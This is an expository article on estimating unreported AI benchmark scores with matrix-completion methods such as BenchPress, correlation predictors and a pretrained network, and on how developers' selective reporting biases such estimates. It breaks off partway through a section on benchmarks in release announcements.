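# Predicting missing AI benchmark scores when developers choose which results to report

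## Evaluation matrices, low rank and missing scores

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, and publish a table of results when they release a model. Combining many of these tables gives an evaluation matrix, with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark, and scores, mostly percentages, in the cells. Most cells in a large evaluation matrix are empty, either because nobody ran that model on that benchmark or because whoever did kept the score private. Researchers estimate the missing scores from the known ones with matrix completion, a family of methods best known from film recommendation, where the rows are customers, the columns are films, and almost every customer has rated only a few.

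OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a release announcement published in September 2026, shows the pattern on a small scale. It compares six models on about forty benchmarks. Scores fill 20 of the 24 cells for the four academic benchmarks, but only 4 of the 12 cells for the two tests of very long inputs. All four of those scores are for OpenAI's own models, so the announcement gives no long-input score for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example.

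What a reader can infer about an untested cell of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) depends on how the observed cells relate to one another and on why somebody chose to fill those cells and not others. Such inferences are also hard to check because, as *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) points out, naturally missing entries have no ground truth.

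### Rank and residuals

An observed cell is a model-benchmark pair whose score is in the matrix, and Ω is the set of observed cells. Missing scores can be predicted only because a model's scores on different benchmarks are related. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, assembled public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells observed, and found that the matrix behaves as if it had a rank of about two.

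The rank of a score matrix is the number of hidden factors needed to reproduce every score. Each factor contributes a model trait times a benchmark weight, and the score is the sum of these products. In a rank-1 matrix, each model i has one trait uᵢ, each benchmark j has one weight vⱼ, and the score is uᵢ × vⱼ. A rank-2 matrix adds the product of a second trait and a second weight. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix, the first factor looks like general capability. The second separates domains, with long-context and coding tests towards one end and competition mathematics and web search towards the other.

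For a matrix without gaps, the singular value decomposition finds these factors by splitting the matrix into layers. Each layer is the product of a list of model traits, a list of benchmark weights and a number called the singular value, which measures how much of the matrix that layer accounts for. The first layer is the best rank-1 approximation, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. The first two layers added together are the best rank-2 approximation, and so on. The rank is the number of layers whose singular value is not zero. Real score tables are never exactly rank 2, because noise adds something to every layer. A table is "close to rank 2" when its first two singular values are large and the rest are small.

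A low-rank matrix has far fewer free numbers than cells, so a partial table might be enough to recover the rest. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, count (2n − r)r free numbers in an n-by-n matrix of rank r. With m rows and n columns, the count is (m + n − r)r. An exactly rank-2 matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks would therefore have 430 free numbers, far fewer than the 2,604 scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos observed. Even that many scores may not be enough, because scores in the wrong cells can leave some of the 430 numbers undetermined.

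The residual is the part of a score that the factors do not explain. In *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2026) write each entry as the product of hidden row and column factors plus a noise term. In benchmark scores, the residual includes both measurement noise and real effects, such as a model's skill at one benchmark that does not help it on others. As examples of noise, Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite shifts of 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and of more than 5 points when the testing software changes. Matrix completion can estimate the factor part of a missing score, but not the residual of a cell that nobody has measured.

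### Three known cells and a gap

The smallest completion problem has two models and two benchmarks.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | a = 80 | b = 40 |
| Model 2 | c = 60 | ? |

If the matrix has rank 1, Model 2 scores three quarters of Model 1's score on Y, as it does on X, so the missing score is bc/a = 40 × 60 / 80 = 30. In terms of traits and weights, a is u₁v₁, b is u₁v₂ and c is u₂v₁, so u₁ and v₁ cancel in bc/a, leaving u₂v₂. *Learning Low Rank Matrices from O(n) Entries* (Keshavan, Montanari and Oh, 2008) uses this rule as its warm-up case. The rule fails only when a, the cell in the corner opposite the gap, is zero.

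If one known score in this example is 3 points too high, the prediction shifts by less than 3 points, because a is the largest of the three scores. The prediction rises from 30 to 32.25 if b is 43 instead of 40, rises to 31.5 if c is 63 instead of 60, and falls to 28.9 if a is 83 instead of 80. Errors can grow when a, the score in the opposite corner, is low, because the rule multiplies any error in c by b/a. With a = 10, b = 40 and c = 5, b/a is 4, so 3 extra points on c raise the prediction from 20 to 32.

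OpenAI's table has a gap of this kind. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but has a dash for Humanity's Last Exam with tools, a harder exam. GPT-6 Astra has 96.0 and 57.2 on the two, so the rule predicts 57.2 × 94.6 / 96.0, or 56.4, for Sol. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (92.6 and 63.8) as the reference instead, the prediction is 65.2. It is 64.2 with Claude Opus 5 and 65.6 with Claude Fable 5.1.

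If the matrix had exactly rank 1, the four answers would agree, but they spread over nine points. The three Claude models do better than Astra on the exam and worse on GPQA Diamond. A single trait with positive weights can't explain this alone, because it would put the models in the same order on both. The reversal could come from a second factor or from residuals, and two columns are too few to tell which. GPQA Diamond is also a poor guide here because all six models score between 92 and 96 on it, so small errors can reverse their order.

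### The table as a graph

The observation graph has a dot for each model and each benchmark, with a line joining a model to a benchmark wherever that cell is observed. In the two-by-two example, it has four dots and three lines, which join Model 1 to X, Model 1 to Y, and Model 2 to X. No line joins Model 2 to Y, but a route connects them through X and then Model 1. The formula uses the scores along this route in order, dividing c by a and then multiplying by b.

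Keshavan and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for rank 1. It finds a model and a benchmark that are three steps apart, computes the missing score, draws the new line, and repeats until every model has a line to every benchmark it can reach by any route. Longer routes work the same way, with alternating multiplications and divisions, and each extra pair of steps adds two more scores, each with its own residual.

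The degree of a dot is the number of lines that meet there, which is the number of observed cells in that row or column. In OpenAI's academic block, GPQA Diamond has degree 6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash has degree 1. A graph is connected when some route leads from any dot to any other. *Rank One Completion for Higher Order Tensors* (2026) proves that, leaving zero scores aside, a partly observed matrix with a rank-1 completion has only one such completion if and only if its graph is connected.

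A connected graph has the fewest lines when it is a tree, meaning it has no closed loops. *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* (2009) shows that trees are exactly the minimal patterns of known scores for completing a rank-1 matrix. A tree over m models and n benchmarks has m + n − 1 lines, the same as the number of free numbers in a rank-1 matrix. Because only one route leads to each missing score, every error along that route goes into the prediction, and there are no other routes to average over.

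### Groups of models with no benchmark in common

Suppose the graph has two disconnected parts. Models A1 and A2 have scores only on benchmarks P and Q, and models B1 and B2 only on R and S. This could happen if two companies each tested their own models on their own suite. The table below shows one number for each observed score and two for each missing score, one from each of two different completions.

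| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 80 | 40 | 80 or 64 | 32 or 25.6 |
| A2 | 60 | 30 | 60 or 48 | 24 or 19.2 |
| B1 | 50 or 62.5 | 25 or 31.3 | 50 | 20 |
| B2 | 75 or 93.8 | 37.5 or 46.9 | 75 | 30 |

Apart from rounding, both completions have rank exactly 1 and match all eight observed scores, so the observed scores give no reason to prefer one completion over the other. Yet A1 beats B2 on every benchmark in the first completion and loses to B2 on every benchmark in the second.

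Multiplying the traits of B1 and B2 by 1.25 and dividing the weights of R and S by 1.25 turns the first completion into the second. This changes every product between the blocks but none inside the B block. Any other positive number would work as well as 1.25, so the missing scores can vary together, limited only by the maximum of 100%. A single bridging score, such as A1 on R, would determine the number and therefore the other seven missing scores.

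More data of the same kind would not help. In *A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, Király and Tomioka (2012) compare two three-by-three tables of rank 1, each with five observed cells. In the first, the graph is connected and the four missing values follow from the two-by-two rule. In the second, the middle cell shares no row or column with the other four observed cells, so one number stays free. They also prove that for almost all matrices of a given rank, whether the missing values have a unique solution depends only on which cells are observed, not on their values.

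Software gives no warning of this and returns numbers either way. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, fitted a standard factor model to every pattern of observed cells in a three-by-three matrix. The fit reached the lowest possible rank when the pattern was connected but not when it was disconnected. In one disconnected example, the filled-in values changed with the random starting point, so analysts can do a simple check by running the predictor from several random starting points and seeing whether the predicted score changes.

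Rank 2 has stricter requirements. Király and Tomioka show that a unique rank-r solution for an m × n table requires at least r(m + n − r) observed cells in total and at least r in every row and column. Joining two sizeable blocks also takes at least r² bridging cells, or four for rank 2. Gemini 3.8 Flash has only one score within OpenAI's academic block, which is too few to determine two traits. Being connected is also no longer enough to make the solution unique. Bai and colleagues give a connected three-by-three table with six observed cells that has more than one rank-2 completion.

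These conditions all apply to exact scores. When scores have residuals, connecting two blocks through only a few observed scores is nearly as bad as not connecting them, because errors in those few scores shift every prediction that links the two blocks. Theorems for noisy data therefore need a measure of how well connected the graph is. *Matrix Completion from General Deterministic Sampling Patterns* (Lee, Mazumder and colleagues, 2023) uses algebraic connectivity, which is zero when the graph is in separate pieces and tends to grow as the number of links between its parts increases.

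### Incoherence and the nuclear norm

Some low-rank matrices cannot be completed reliably even when the graph is well connected. Candès and Recht give the example of a table of zeros with a single 1 in one corner. Its rank is 1, since one model has a non-zero trait and one benchmark has a non-zero weight. Someone who sees a random 90% of the cells has a 10% chance of seeing only zeros, and would then have no reason to guess that any hidden cell is different. The two-by-two rule fails because it divides by zero. Among benchmark scores, the closest equivalent would be a test of a skill that no other test measures, on which only one model scores much above zero.

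Incoherence excludes such cases by requiring that no single row or column carry a large share of the hidden factors. The coherence of the rows is calculated from the trait lists in the singular value decomposition, scaled so that the squares in each list add up to 1. It equals the largest sum of squares in any model's row, multiplied by n/r, where n is the number of rows. Coherence is 1 when all rows share equally in the factors and reaches its maximum, n/r, when some row has a factor to itself, as in the single-cell matrix. When coherence is low, each factor affects many cells, so seeing some of them is informative about the rest. But incoherence is a property of the complete matrix, so nobody can verify it from a partial one.

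Candès and Recht point out that finding the lowest-rank matrix that agrees with every observed cell is intractable except for tiny tables. Nuclear norm minimisation replaces the rank, which is the number of non-zero singular values, with the sum of the singular values, and chooses the matrix with the smallest sum that fits the observed cells. The sum is a convex function, so a search that keeps reducing it cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and standard software can solve the problem. For noisy scores, Lee and colleagues use a version that allows a set amount of total misfit. With the scores 80, 40 and 60 from the example above, the sum is smallest when the fourth cell is exactly 30, the rank-1 answer. With the fragile scores 10, 40 and 5, it is smallest at 10, although the rank-1 answer is 20, because the smaller entry lowers the sum by more than the extra rank adds. Theorems about exact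 recovery give conditions under which minimising the sum produces the true matrix.

### Why a cell is empty

Ω records which cells are missing but not why. Statisticians, following Roderick Little and Donald Rubin, sort the reasons into three kinds. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) defines these for a table of ratings, and the definitions apply directly to scores.

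Scores are missing completely at random when the chance of observing a cell does not depend on any score, observed or missing. For example, an institute would produce such a table if it tossed a coin for every model-benchmark pair and ran the test only when the coin came up heads. The best-known recovery theorems, including Candès and Recht's, assume something close to this.

Scores are "missing at random", a term that can mislead, when the chance that a score is missing depends only on data already in the table. Suppose a laboratory runs an expensive agent benchmark only on models that score at least 80 on a coding test. The agent scores will come mostly from strong models, but the coding scores used to select those models are all in the table, so an analyst can account for them. Marlin and colleagues show that an analyst using standard likelihood methods can then ignore how the gaps arose,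 provided the statistical model of the scores is correct.

Scores are "missing not at random" when the chance of observing a score depends on the score itself, even after accounting for all the observed data. A simple example is a developer who runs a benchmark, dislikes the result and leaves it out of the announcement.

The ratings people volunteer can differ greatly from those they would give to items chosen at random. Marlin and colleagues measured this difference by collecting ratings that would otherwise have been missing. Users of Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service normally chose which songs to rate, but in 2006 the researchers also asked them to rate ten songs drawn at random. Among 5,400 of these users, ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer for the random songs than for the self-chosen ones, and about 65% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.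 A predictor trained on some volunteered ratings and tested on others can therefore do well on the test and still be badly wrong about the songs people skipped. The size of the gap among music listeners is not an estimate for AI developers, who have different motives and face rivals and customers who expect certain benchmarks.

Matrix completion also depends on which part of a score drives the choice to report it. Agarwal and colleagues let the pattern of observed cells depend on the hidden factors in any way, provided that the residuals average zero given the factors and the pattern. A company that reports mostly coding benchmarks because its models are good at coding can meet this condition, because its published scores are high but no higher than the factors imply. A company breaks the condition if it drops a result for being lower than the model's other scores suggested. The residuals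 of the reported scores then average above zero, and a better-connected graph does not remove this bias, because the predictor can learn only from reported scores. Agarwal and colleagues call their condition fundamentally untestable, so an outsider who relies on it has to argue from what is known about how developers choose which results to report.

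## Predictors that fill in missing benchmark scores

In June 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos released BenchPress alongside their score matrix. The program fills every gap in such a matrix by adapting a method from film recommendation, and it relies on the scores being close to low rank. Other predictors rely on correlations between pairs of benchmarks, training on artificial tables, or a language model's knowledge of other models. Researchers have tested these predictors on different tables and hidden different cells, so error figures are comparable only within a study.

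### Building the BenchPress matrix

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started from a few recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected the scores in each model's launch post, system card, technical report and model card. These documents usually compare the new model with some competitors, so they then collected scores from the competitors' documents, and repeated this until they found no new models. They filled some of the remaining gaps from public leaderboards. When sources gave different scores, they gave the launch post priority and ranked leaderboards last, so the matrix leans towards developers' own figures.

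By May 2026 this raw table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%). Some rows were the same model at different settings, and some columns were versions of the same benchmark. These near-duplicates would have made prediction look easier than it is, because a predictor could copy a score from one to another. Merging them left 181 models, 304 benchmarks and 4,177 scores.

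The researchers then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, repeating the filter until it removed nothing more. This left the 84-by-133 matrix introduced earlier, with 2,604 scores in 23.3% of its cells. The filter removed 38% of the scores but 80% of the cells, so the higher fill rate comes from discarding the emptiest rows and columns. Most of the study's results are based on this denser matrix, but predicting a score for one of the 97 discarded models means working with a sparser one.

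The choice of cut-off does not seem to inflate BenchPress's apparent accuracy. Its median absolute error on hidden scores is 4.63 points on the adopted matrix, 4.92 with no cut, and 3.83 on a stricter 53-by-53 table that is nearly half full. However, each error is calculated only from the scores left after that cut, and obscure models supply few of the hidden scores even when they are included.

An August 2026 update brought the raw collection to 283 models, 712 benchmarks and 8,713 scores. The same cut-offs now leave 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with 4,905 scores filling 15.0% of the cells. The number of cells nearly tripled while the number of scores less than doubled, because new benchmarks appear faster than anyone runs old models on them. The median error on hidden scores was 4.43 points.

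### The evidence for two factors

To find the best rank for prediction, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores and predicted them at a range of ranks with Soft-Impute, a standard matrix-completion method. Their version puts a first guess in each gap, computes the best approximation of the chosen rank to the whole table, and replaces only the guesses with the approximation's values. It repeats the last two steps until the values settle. The error was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks, both on raw scores and on a transformed scale.

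The predictor could have achieved this result by copying scores from a close relative of the hidden model. To check, the researchers removed the 17 newest models and predicted each one's remaining scores separately, using the older models and two thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 was still best on the transformed scale, but ranks 1, 2 and 3 were too close to separate on raw scores.

The best rank for prediction may differ from the number of factors that shape the scores. Adding a third factor to a model of an 84-by-133 matrix raises the number of free parameters from 430 to 642, and the predictor must estimate all of them from the visible scores. Including a real but minor factor can therefore make predictions worse, because estimating it can add more error than the factor removes. The sweep is good evidence that the present data can support only about two factors, but weaker evidence that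 a third does not exist.

For the other line of evidence, the researchers took the largest blocks in which every model has a score on every benchmark, subtracted each benchmark's average, and measured how much of the remaining variance the leading factors explain. The last column below gives the smallest share that the top two factors could explain in a block of that shape, which is what they would explain if every factor explained an equal share.

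| Benchmarks | Models | One factor | Two factors | Smallest possible for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 40% |

The shares are well above the minimum, and a single factor accounts for most of them. But the blocks are tiny. Even if none overlapped, they would contain only 393 scores, while the matrix has 8,568 empty cells. One block has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and another has 42 models but only four benchmarks. The blocks are also complete because many developers report those benchmarks for those models, so they are unlikely to include niche benchmarks that measure something unusual or old models that nobody tests any more. Subtracting averages also does not remove differences in spread, so benchmarks with widely varying scores count for more than those with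 similar scores.

In the reported scores alone, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with the first factor. The factor's ranking of the models also agrees closely with their ranking by a plain average of standardised scores (a rank correlation of 0.89). Almost every benchmark therefore seems to reflect a general factor, at least among the models with reported scores on it. The second factor has less support of this kind because its description comes from a table that rank-2 completion had already filled in.

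Correlations between individual benchmarks look even stronger, but many are based on little data. The typical benchmark correlates at 0.97 with its closest match. The search for that match covered as many as 132 candidates and accepted pairs with only five models scored on both, so some near-perfect correlations are likely to occur by chance. GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, correlate at 0.99 across five frontier models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute this to the choice of models rather than any real similarity between the tests.

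Two factors are not always enough for other tables. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) counted how many factors were needed to explain 90% of the variance when every benchmark has equal weight. The 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, needed two. A set of 56 tasks for testing text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, needed six, and a table of 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards needed eight. The pooled table is the closest of the three to the BenchPress matrix in variety. It is still nearly low rank, but a predictor limited to two factors would miss some of its structure.

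Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe earlier studies with similar results. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported that one factor explained 85% of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They called it g, after the general factor in human intelligence tests. In 2025, Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found a general axis and a smaller one tied to the company that made the model. A dominant general factor has appeared each time, but the number and meaning of the minor factors have changed with the models and benchmarks included.

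### How BenchPress computes a score

BenchPress first applies the logit transform to percentage scores, replacing a score s with log(s / (100 − s)). On the new scale, a rise from 50% to 60% becomes 0.41, and a rise from 85% to 95% becomes 1.21. This suits benchmarks near their ceiling, where a few points can separate models that differ a lot. BenchPress leaves other scores, such as chess-style ratings, unchanged.

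Next, it standardises each column, subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Call the resulting value for model i on benchmark j xᵢⱼ. BenchPress predicts it as

μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + uᵢ·vⱼ

where μ is the average of all observed cells, αᵢ is how far the model's own average lies above μ, and βⱼ is the same for the benchmark. The last term, the rank-2 correction, is the sum of two trait-times-weight products. BenchPress chooses traits and weights to minimise

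Σ (xᵢⱼ − μ − αᵢ − βⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)² + λ (Σ |uᵢ|² + Σ |vⱼ|²)

where the first sum runs over the observed cells Ω, the other two run over all models and all benchmarks, and λ is 0.1. The λ term penalises large traits and weights, which keeps the program from inventing an extreme profile to fit a few odd scores.

Finding the best traits and weights together is hard, but finding either is easy when the other is known. BenchPress therefore uses alternating least squares, which starts with random weights, solves for the best traits, then holds those traits fixed while solving for the best weights, and repeats both steps. For example, suppose there is one factor instead of two, and a model scores 0.4 above what the averages imply on a benchmark with weight 1 and 0.2 below on a benchmark with weight −1. The model's best trait is (0.4 × 1 + (−0.2) × (−1)) / (1² + (−1)² + 0.1), or 0.29. On a third benchmark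 with weight 0.5, the correction would be 0.14.

Finally, BenchPress reverses the standardisation and the logit transform. Say a benchmark's average is 1.0 on the logit scale, which corresponds to 73%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A model that averages half a standard deviation above its peers would get 1.4, or 80%. If the correction adds another quarter of a standard deviation, the prediction becomes 1.6, or 83%.

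"Rank 2" describes only the correction. After standardisation, μ and every βⱼ are zero, so the prediction is the model's average plus the correction. Reversing the standardisation adds back the benchmark's average. With both averages included, the complete prediction can have rank 4 on the logit scale.

BenchPress averages ten runs because the result can depend on the random starting weights. Averaging makes the predictions steadier, but it also hides disagreement between runs, which could show that the data don't determine a score. The penalty also hides this disagreement by pulling poorly supported corrections towards zero.

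Standardising over the observed scores can also make predictions for weak models too high when only strong models have scores on a benchmark. Suppose every model has a score on benchmark A, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. Only strong models have scores on benchmark B, and they average 75 on A and 40 on B, with a standard deviation of 10 on each. (The logit step doesn't affect the argument.) A weak model that scores 45 on A is one standard deviation below the average of all models, so from that alone the program would put it one standard deviation below average on B, at 30. But it is three standard deviations below the strong models' average on A, so if B follows A it should score about 10. The rank-2 correction can repair some of this error, but we can't measure how much by hiding known scores and predicting them, because every known score on B belongs to a strong model.

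### Accuracy on hidden scores

For the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid part of every model's row at random, predicted the hidden scores from the rest of the matrix, and repeated this with ten random splits. They describe the test both as hiding half of each row and as using three folds, which would normally hide a third. The median absolute error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when predicting each benchmark's average.

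The researchers tried twelve prediction methods with seven ways of transforming the scores. The table gives the median percentage error for most of the methods after the logit transform. A prediction of 44 for a true score of 40 counts as a 10% error.

| Method | Median error | Hidden cells predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on similar models | 7.75% | 72% |
| BenchPress | 7.77% | 100% |
| Regression on similar benchmarks | 7.95% | 79% |
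| Soft-Impute, rank 2 | 8.49% | 100% |
| Average of the nearest models | 9.40% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 9.65% | 100% |
| Non-negative factorisation | 10.12% | 100% |
| Nuclear norm minimisation | 10.97% | 100% |
| Model's average | 11.83% | 100% |
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation | 13.07% | 100% |
| Benchmark's average | 15.56% | 100% |

The regressions match BenchPress only on the cells they fill in. They leave a cell blank when too few models or benchmarks overlap, which excludes many of the cells that are hardest to predict. BenchPress has an error of 8.25% without the logit transform, so the transform matters less than one might expect.

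Methods with nearly the same assumption can differ widely in accuracy. Probabilistic matrix factorisation also multiplies hidden traits by hidden weights, but it has no separate term for a model's average score, and it predicted scores less accurately than that average alone. Soft-Impute also lacks this term but was nearly as accurate as BenchPress. Accuracy therefore depends on the fitting procedure as well as the low-rank assumption.

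Many recovery theorems are about nuclear norm minimisation, but its error here was about 40% higher than that of BenchPress. Tuning selected the largest penalty available, so a larger one might have reduced the error. Even so, a theorem about nuclear norm minimisation does not automatically apply to the predictor people would use.

Users often care more about which model is better than about exact scores. In pairs of models on the same benchmark, with at least one of the two scores hidden, BenchPress got the order right 83.8% of the time. In about three quarters of the pairs, the true scores are at least five points apart, and for those it was right 92.1% of the time. It is less good at identifying the top models. When the researchers used the completed columns to list the top tenth of models on each benchmark, the typical list contained 72% of the right ones.

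BenchPress also works on tables that other people assembled. On scores from HELM, Stanford's evaluation project, its median error was 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for guessing each benchmark's median. On Every Eval Ever, a community collection, it was 2.89 points, compared with 7.00. BenchPress's errors on the two tables are almost identical in points, but it cut the error of the simple guess by 30% on HELM and 59% on Every Eval Ever, so an error in points is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores vary.

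Zeng and Papailiopoulos also compared BenchPress with observational scaling laws, a method that Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published in 2024. The method uses a fixed set of benchmarks to compute a few capability values for each model, then fits a separate curve for each benchmark it predicts. With the eight benchmarks that had the most scores as the fixed set, its median error on the BenchPress matrix was 5.94 points, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress. The method was designed for nearly complete tables and for predicting strong models from weaker ones, so this test was outside its intended use.

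### Which scores are harder to predict

Errors vary widely around the median. The typical error for the hardest model to predict is about 40 times that for the easiest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested sixteen possible reasons for this variation, some by correlating a feature with the error and others by deleting data and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Eight held up on both of their error measures.

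A benchmark is easier to predict when its scores vary little, when many models have scores on it, and when another benchmark tracks it closely. A model's scores are easier to predict when many of them are already known, when another model has a very similar score profile, and when the matrix includes models released not long before it. Scores are also easier to predict for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for models that score high.

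Deleting all benchmarks in the same category made no detectable difference. Deleting all models from the same company also made no detectable difference by the study's strict standard, though the effect narrowly missed the threshold on one of the two measures. The predictor seems to rely more on similar patterns of scores than on category or company labels.

These findings suggest that errors on the empty cells are larger than 4.6 points. Randomly hidden test scores come mostly from well-covered models, but most of the gaps are in poorly covered ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores in the matrix that can be used for testing and 54 gaps, while xAI's Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores and 112 gaps. The same imbalance affects benchmarks. In a separate experiment on 23 popular benchmarks, the median error was 5.83 points when the program had five models' scores on the benchmark being predicted,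 and 4.69 when it had twenty. Many columns in the full matrix have fewer than twenty scores.

None of this accounts for why scores are missing. It would hold even if the empty cells were chosen at random from cells with the same amount of surrounding data. The study also tests newly released models, chooses a few benchmarks to run first and gives prediction intervals, but these address other parts of the problem.

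### Predicting from correlations

Smola uses a simpler predictor with no limit on rank. It estimates the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, treats a model's standardised scores as a draw from a joint normal distribution with those correlations, and predicts each unknown score by its expected value given the known ones. In symbols, if A is the set of benchmarks with known scores z_A, the prediction for benchmark j is

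R_jA (R_AA + λI)⁻¹ z_A

where R_jA holds the correlations between j and the known benchmarks, R_AA holds the correlations among the known benchmarks, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small stabilising constant, 0.01.

If a known benchmark correlates at 0.8 with the target, a model one standard deviation above average on the known benchmark is predicted to be about 0.8 standard deviations above average on the target. Adding a second known benchmark, correlated at 0.7 with the target and 0.6 with the first, gives the two benchmarks weights of about 0.59 and 0.34. These weights are smaller than the correlations with the target because the known benchmarks overlap, and the formula avoids counting the shared part twice. The formula doesn't require scores to follow a normal distribution, even though its derivation assumes one. It is the best linear predictor for any distribution with those correlations,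 provided they are correct.

Smola held out whole models and predicted their scores from five chosen benchmarks, or from as many of the five as each model had scores for. Smola evaluated the predictions by R², the share of variance they explain, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing each benchmark's average. The table compares the correlation method with two forms of matrix completion, using the same five benchmarks and held-out models.

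| Table | Models × benchmarks | Filled | Correlations | Nuclear norm | Limited rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.919 | 0.792 | 0.900 |
| Text embedding | 263 × 56 | 77.3% | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.716 |
| Nine leaderboards | 118 × 114 | 31.2% | 0.614 | 0.448 | 0.564 |
| Early BenchPress matrix | 83 × 49 | 33.8% | 0.053 | 0.179 | 0.022 |

The correlation method has the highest figure on the first three tables. On an early version of the BenchPress matrix, none of the three methods does much better than guessing averages, and the differences between them could be due to chance. That matrix had about 1,375 scores, and the correlation method had to estimate 1,176 correlations from them. The estimates were so poor that they implied an R² of 0.756 for a set of five benchmarks whose actual R² was −0.085.

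A low fill rate can't be the whole explanation, because the table from nine leaderboards is slightly emptier and far more predictable. A leaderboard usually runs each model on its whole suite, so benchmarks from the same suite have many models in common. The pooled table also keeps copies of the same benchmark from different leaderboards as separate columns, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed such duplicates. When Smola hid whole groups of related benchmarks and chose the five from outside each group, R² for the hidden groups was only 0.284. Much of the accuracy on that table seems to depend on the known scores including a benchmark closely related to the target.

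Differences between the tests may explain why R² was near zero on the early matrix while the median error was 4.6 points on the later one. BenchPress had at least half of each model's row, while the correlation method had at most five scores, and the later matrix has nearly twice as many scores as the early one. A few large misses can also produce a poor R² even when most predictions are close. If nine predictions are off by 4 points and one by 40, the median error is 4, but the one large miss accounts for more than 90% of the squared error on which R² depends.

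The logit transform helped BenchPress a little but lowered R² for the best choices of benchmarks on three of Smola's four tables. The two studies used different predictors and different measures of error, so neither result is enough to decide whether to use the transform on another table.

When a table has many gaps, the correlation method estimates its correlations by assuming that scores are missing at random. Smola calls this unlikely, because a model's age, maker and popularity affect which benchmarks people run on it.

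### A network trained on artificial tables

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* introduces MatrixFormer, a neural network with about 78 million parameters that can fill in new tables without fitting a new model to each one. Its developers trained it on more than a million artificial matrices with some entries hidden. Some matrices had exactly low rank, while others had long tails of minor factors. Entries were hidden at random, in a pattern, or according to their values. When the network processes a new table, each cell draws on the other cells in its row and then on those in its column, for eight rounds. The network then produces a range of likely values for every missing entry.

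The network seems to have learned something like factor analysis during training. When its developers gave it new low-rank matrices with 60% of the entries hidden, they could read the true row factors from its internal state almost perfectly, provided the rank was small compared with the size of the matrix.

With 15 known benchmarks, MatrixFormer had a higher R² than kernel ridge regression, a standard method for fitting curves, on two sparse tables, the one from nine leaderboards and an early BenchPress matrix. It had a lower R² on two fuller tables, MMLU and the text-embedding tasks. One would expect this pattern, since prior training on other tables should help more when more scores are missing.

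The network predicted less accurately when an entry's own value affected whether it was hidden, even though it had been trained on such data. In its developers' tests on twelve ordinary data tables, such as house prices and wine measurements, its average error was 1.54 in this case, more than double the 0.69 when entries were hidden completely at random. Soft-Impute's error rose more, from 0.69 to 2.19. These tables have nothing to do with AI models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to benchmark scores.

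### Asking a language model

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to guess the scores they had hidden from BenchPress. For each hidden score, the prompt included the target model's visible scores and the scores of five similar models on the same benchmark. With the real names of models and benchmarks, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.50 points, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress on the same hidden scores. Replacing the names with neutral labels raised GPT-5.5's median error to 4.70 points.

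The names therefore improved the predictions by about 1.2 points. Some of that gain could come from legitimate knowledge, such as that one benchmark resembles another or that a company's models tend to be good at coding, and some could come from memory, because every hidden score in this test was public and GPT-5.5 may have seen it in training. Memory would not help predict a score that nobody has published, so the result with neutral labels is the safer guide to how well a language model would fill a real gap.

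## How developers decide which cells are filled

Developers choose which benchmarks and rival models to include when they publish scores for a new model. Outsiders rarely see what else a company ran, but they can count what it published, interview its staff and rerun some of the tests. For matrix completion, the main question is whether a developer's choice depends on the residual, which is the part of a score that the hidden factors do not explain, or only on traits such as a model's general strength, age or maker.

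### Benchmarks in release announcements

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 large developers, seven Western and four Chinese. The main announcements of these releases mentioned 231 benchmarks, counting variants of the same test once. Of these, 146 (63.2%) each appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The announcements for 27 releases mentioned no benchmarks.

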